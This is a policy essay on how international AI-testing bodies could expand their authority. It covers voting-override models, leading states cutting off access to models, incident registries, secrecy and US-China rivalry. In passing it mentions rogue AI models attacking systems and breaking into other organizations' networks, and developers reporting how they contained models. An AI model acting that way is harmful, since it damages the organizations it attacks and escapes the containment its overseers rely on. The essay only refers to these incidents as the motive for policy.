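The five-state example shows that a favourable voting rule gives little protection to a body that depends on one country's models. The states prefer levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The officials can keep a level of 8 if an override takes five votes, 6 if it takes four, and 5 if it takes three.

Suppose the state at 2 is the leading AI state, and it would tell its developers to stop cooperating once the level passed 3. Under unanimity the officials could still go to 8 without being overridden, but they would have no advanced models to test, so they do better to stop at 3. The limit is the lower of two levels, the one at which the other states would override the officials and the one at which the leading AI state would cut off access.

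| States needed to override | Limit if access is secure | Limit if the AI state cuts access above 3 | Limit if it cuts access above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Four | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Three | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The more the leading AI state learns from the body's international testers, the more it will tolerate before it ends their access. The United States has its own testing centre and most of the leading developers, so it would probably lose less than Britain by cutting them off. If a serious accident convinced Washington that it needed foreign cooperation, its tolerance might rise from 3 to 6. The voting rule would then matter again, as the last column shows.

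New formal powers would not remove this limit. If three votes were enough, the officials in the original example could get approval to move from 3 to just under 7. But if the leading AI state still cut off access above 3, they could not use the extra authority for anything that required its models.

With two leading AI states, the limit could be tighter. A body that needs access to both American and Chinese models has to satisfy whichever government is less tolerant. It could continue testing only one country's models, but that country might ask why its companies face tests that its rival's do not.

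The limit applies only to work for which the body needs the models. Officials can often collect incident reports, compare national rules or train regulators without them, and can also test models that anyone can download, as AISI has done with Chinese ones. For these tasks the voting limits still apply, unless the state can withhold something else important, such as a large part of the budget.

### Why states might allow it

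Many governments cannot test advanced models themselves. The Call asks for every region to have access to "trusted evaluation", which is a reasonable request from a country that will use American or Chinese systems whatever happens. Kratsios would have these countries build their own expertise, but few can afford an institute like AISI. If they instead relied on international officials for years, those officials could influence what the governments consider dangerous and what they want done about it. The governments would also find it hard to cut an office whose advice they depended on.

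This dependence is strongest in countries with no leading developers, so it helps the officials win votes more than it helps them get access. It could still help indirectly, because a country with a large market may tell developers that it will buy only models an international body has checked. American companies would then have their own reasons to ask Washington for permission to cooperate.

Fear may be more effective with the leading AI states. IAEA inspectors gained new methods after governments learned how much Iraq had hidden, and several incidents in 2026 have similarly worried governments about AI. After the Chapel Hill meeting, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for common testing standards, stronger verification and international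 reporting of serious incidents. When Xi Jinping visited the White House the next day, he said China and the United States both had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Fear doesn't necessarily lead to a larger international mandate. In October Virkkunen said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue systems. A frightened government may prefer to strengthen its own agencies, because it has more control over them. When Iraq's nuclear programme came to light, the IAEA already had inspectors, safeguards agreements and staff with proposals to make. No AI body has a comparable starting point, except perhaps the EU AI Office within Europe.

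An incident registry probably has the best chance of widening its mandate, because its first tasks would look clerical. Its staff would have to define a serious incident. They would then find that reports from different countries were hard to compare, so they would design a common form. Developers might have to describe on the form how they had contained the model, and after a few dozen reports the staff would know which methods tended to fail. They could then publish advice, and insurers and national regulators might start to require developers to follow it, without governments ever having voted to let an international body regulate developers.

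The registry could do some of this without a developer's help. When a model breaks into another organization's systems, the victim or its government can report it. The American position is also compatible with such a body, since the Carolina Principles support voluntary cooperation and Kratsios accepts the sharing of best practices. However, governments and companies could omit their most embarrassing or sensitive incidents. Without a right to investigate, the registry's staff would struggle to tell whether a developer with few reports had few incidents or was withholding them.

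### Why they might refuse

Secrecy is the most serious obstacle to any body that wants to do more than collect reports. A good test of a model's cyber abilities shows how to attack real systems and may reveal weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Business Standard interpreted the American restrictions in June as a sign that Washington does not want models capable of powerful cyberattacks to reach its adversaries. An international staff would normally include citizens of countries that other members regard as adversaries.

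The IAEA handles a version of this problem by letting governments cover sensitive equipment during a visit. This is harder with AI because a tester can't judge how well a model attacks networks if the most worrying attacks are off limits, whereas an IAEA inspector can often do the job without seeing the covered equipment. National institutes could run the secret tests and give an international body only the conclusions, but its officials would then have to trust institutes that answer to governments.

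Governments can also use the line between civilian and military AI to keep officials out. WAICO's agreement and the UN panel's terms both exclude military AI. The same model can be used to write ordinary software or to attack a power company, so a government that did not want foreigners to examine it could declare it a matter of national security.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes each government suspicious of a body that the other supports. In the week of the Chapel Hill meeting, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI. It singled out Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models. The United States has drafted a warning that countries could lose their membership in Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, if they also join a competing Chinese system. Sytnik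 expects Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, to be the first country to learn whether the United States will act on the warning.

The rivalry might occasionally help officials. Countries that can choose between WAICO and an American-led group have more bargaining power over both, and either organization might tolerate an active secretariat if it attracted members. But neither leading power has much reason to let officials from its own organization inspect its models, and each would object to inspection by officials from the other's.

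The European governments of 1957 did not expect judges to turn a procedure for clarifying European rules into a way of enforcing them. Governments negotiating an AI agreement can learn from that history and write a narrower mandate. The UN panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", and WAICO's members will settle disputes through consultation, without compulsory arbitration, so there may be no court to endorse a broad reading of its powers. Whether or not the negotiators had Europe in mind, these terms block some of the ways the Commission and the Court expanded their powers.

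Careful drafting has limits, though. EU governments restricted the Court in some new fields at Maastricht and Amsterdam, then removed most of those restrictions at Lisbon. AI also changes faster than governments can amend an agreement, so a body whose mandate leaves officials no discretion may be useless within a few years. States that want a body to keep up will have to leave it some discretion.

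### The objection that nobody voted for it

If officials did find a way to expand their authority against governments' wishes, the people affected by their decisions would not have agreed to this, even indirectly. Voters who can remove a government for signing a treaty they dislike have no way to remove an official in Geneva or Shanghai who later broadens its scope. In the five-state example, officials under unanimity keep their authority at 8 although four of the five states want less. If those four are democracies whose governments reflect public opinion, the officials are defying most of the public they serve.

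One reply is that states consent in advance, since they give officials discretion to handle problems they can't foresee and can withdraw it if they dislike the results. This argument justifies discretion, and new powers that officials persuade governments to approve, but it is a weak defence of slippage, particularly when one satisfied government can block the withdrawal.

A stronger reply is that if international officials do nothing, companies and one or two governments will still make decisions that affect everyone else, without asking them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Security Council that AI companies in San Francisco should not make the biggest decisions by themselves if the technology is to be democratic, Hürriyet Daily News reported. He wanted governments accountable to the public to help make them. But a voter in Kenya or Denmark has no say over the US government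 either.

This reply shows that the status quo also lacks consent, and it is a good argument for states to create an international body with real authority. But it does not entitle officials to take that authority on their own. They might make better decisions than a company would, but people outside the United States and China would still have no way to remove them. Votes among governments are only an imperfect remedy, since many UN members are not democracies and the smallest country's vote counts as much as India's.

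States could meet part of the objection by letting new tasks expire. Suppose officials may raise their authority when a new danger appears, but it returns to its old level of 3 after three years unless the states renew it. If renewal takes all five votes, the state at 2 will end any expansion. If renewal takes only three, the officials can keep any level below 7, because the states at 5, 6 and 8 all prefer that to a return to 3. Under the three-vote rule, the officials could act quickly in an emergency but would need majority support to continue.

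Renewal votes would also give officials a reason to avoid offending governments as the deadline approached. That is a disadvantage for a body whose job includes telling powerful states that their companies' models are unsafe. A renewal vote would not help with access either, because the leading AI state could lose the vote and still tell its developers not to cooperate.
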